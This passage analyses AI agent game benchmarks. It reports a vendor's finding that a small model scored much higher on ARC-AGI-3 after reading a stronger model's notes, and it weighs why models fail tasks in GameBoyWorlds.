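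Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that a small model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 37.33 to 96.42 after it read notes by a stronger model that had played them. The small model could evidently carry out the solutions, so its low score came mostly from failing to work them out. The result also shows that a game's novelty adds little to a test once a model can read notes on the game. However, the result comes from a vendor, and the notes may have contained exact moves as well as rules.

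No such comparison exists for the short tasks in *GameBoyWorlds*, but the low scores seem to be mostly due to the tasks' difficulty, because the models also did badly in famous games and failed at walking and lining up. Unfamiliarity is more likely to explain the failure to find a first Pokémon in *Brown*. A first test of this would be to add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that the professor lives in the next town to the south.
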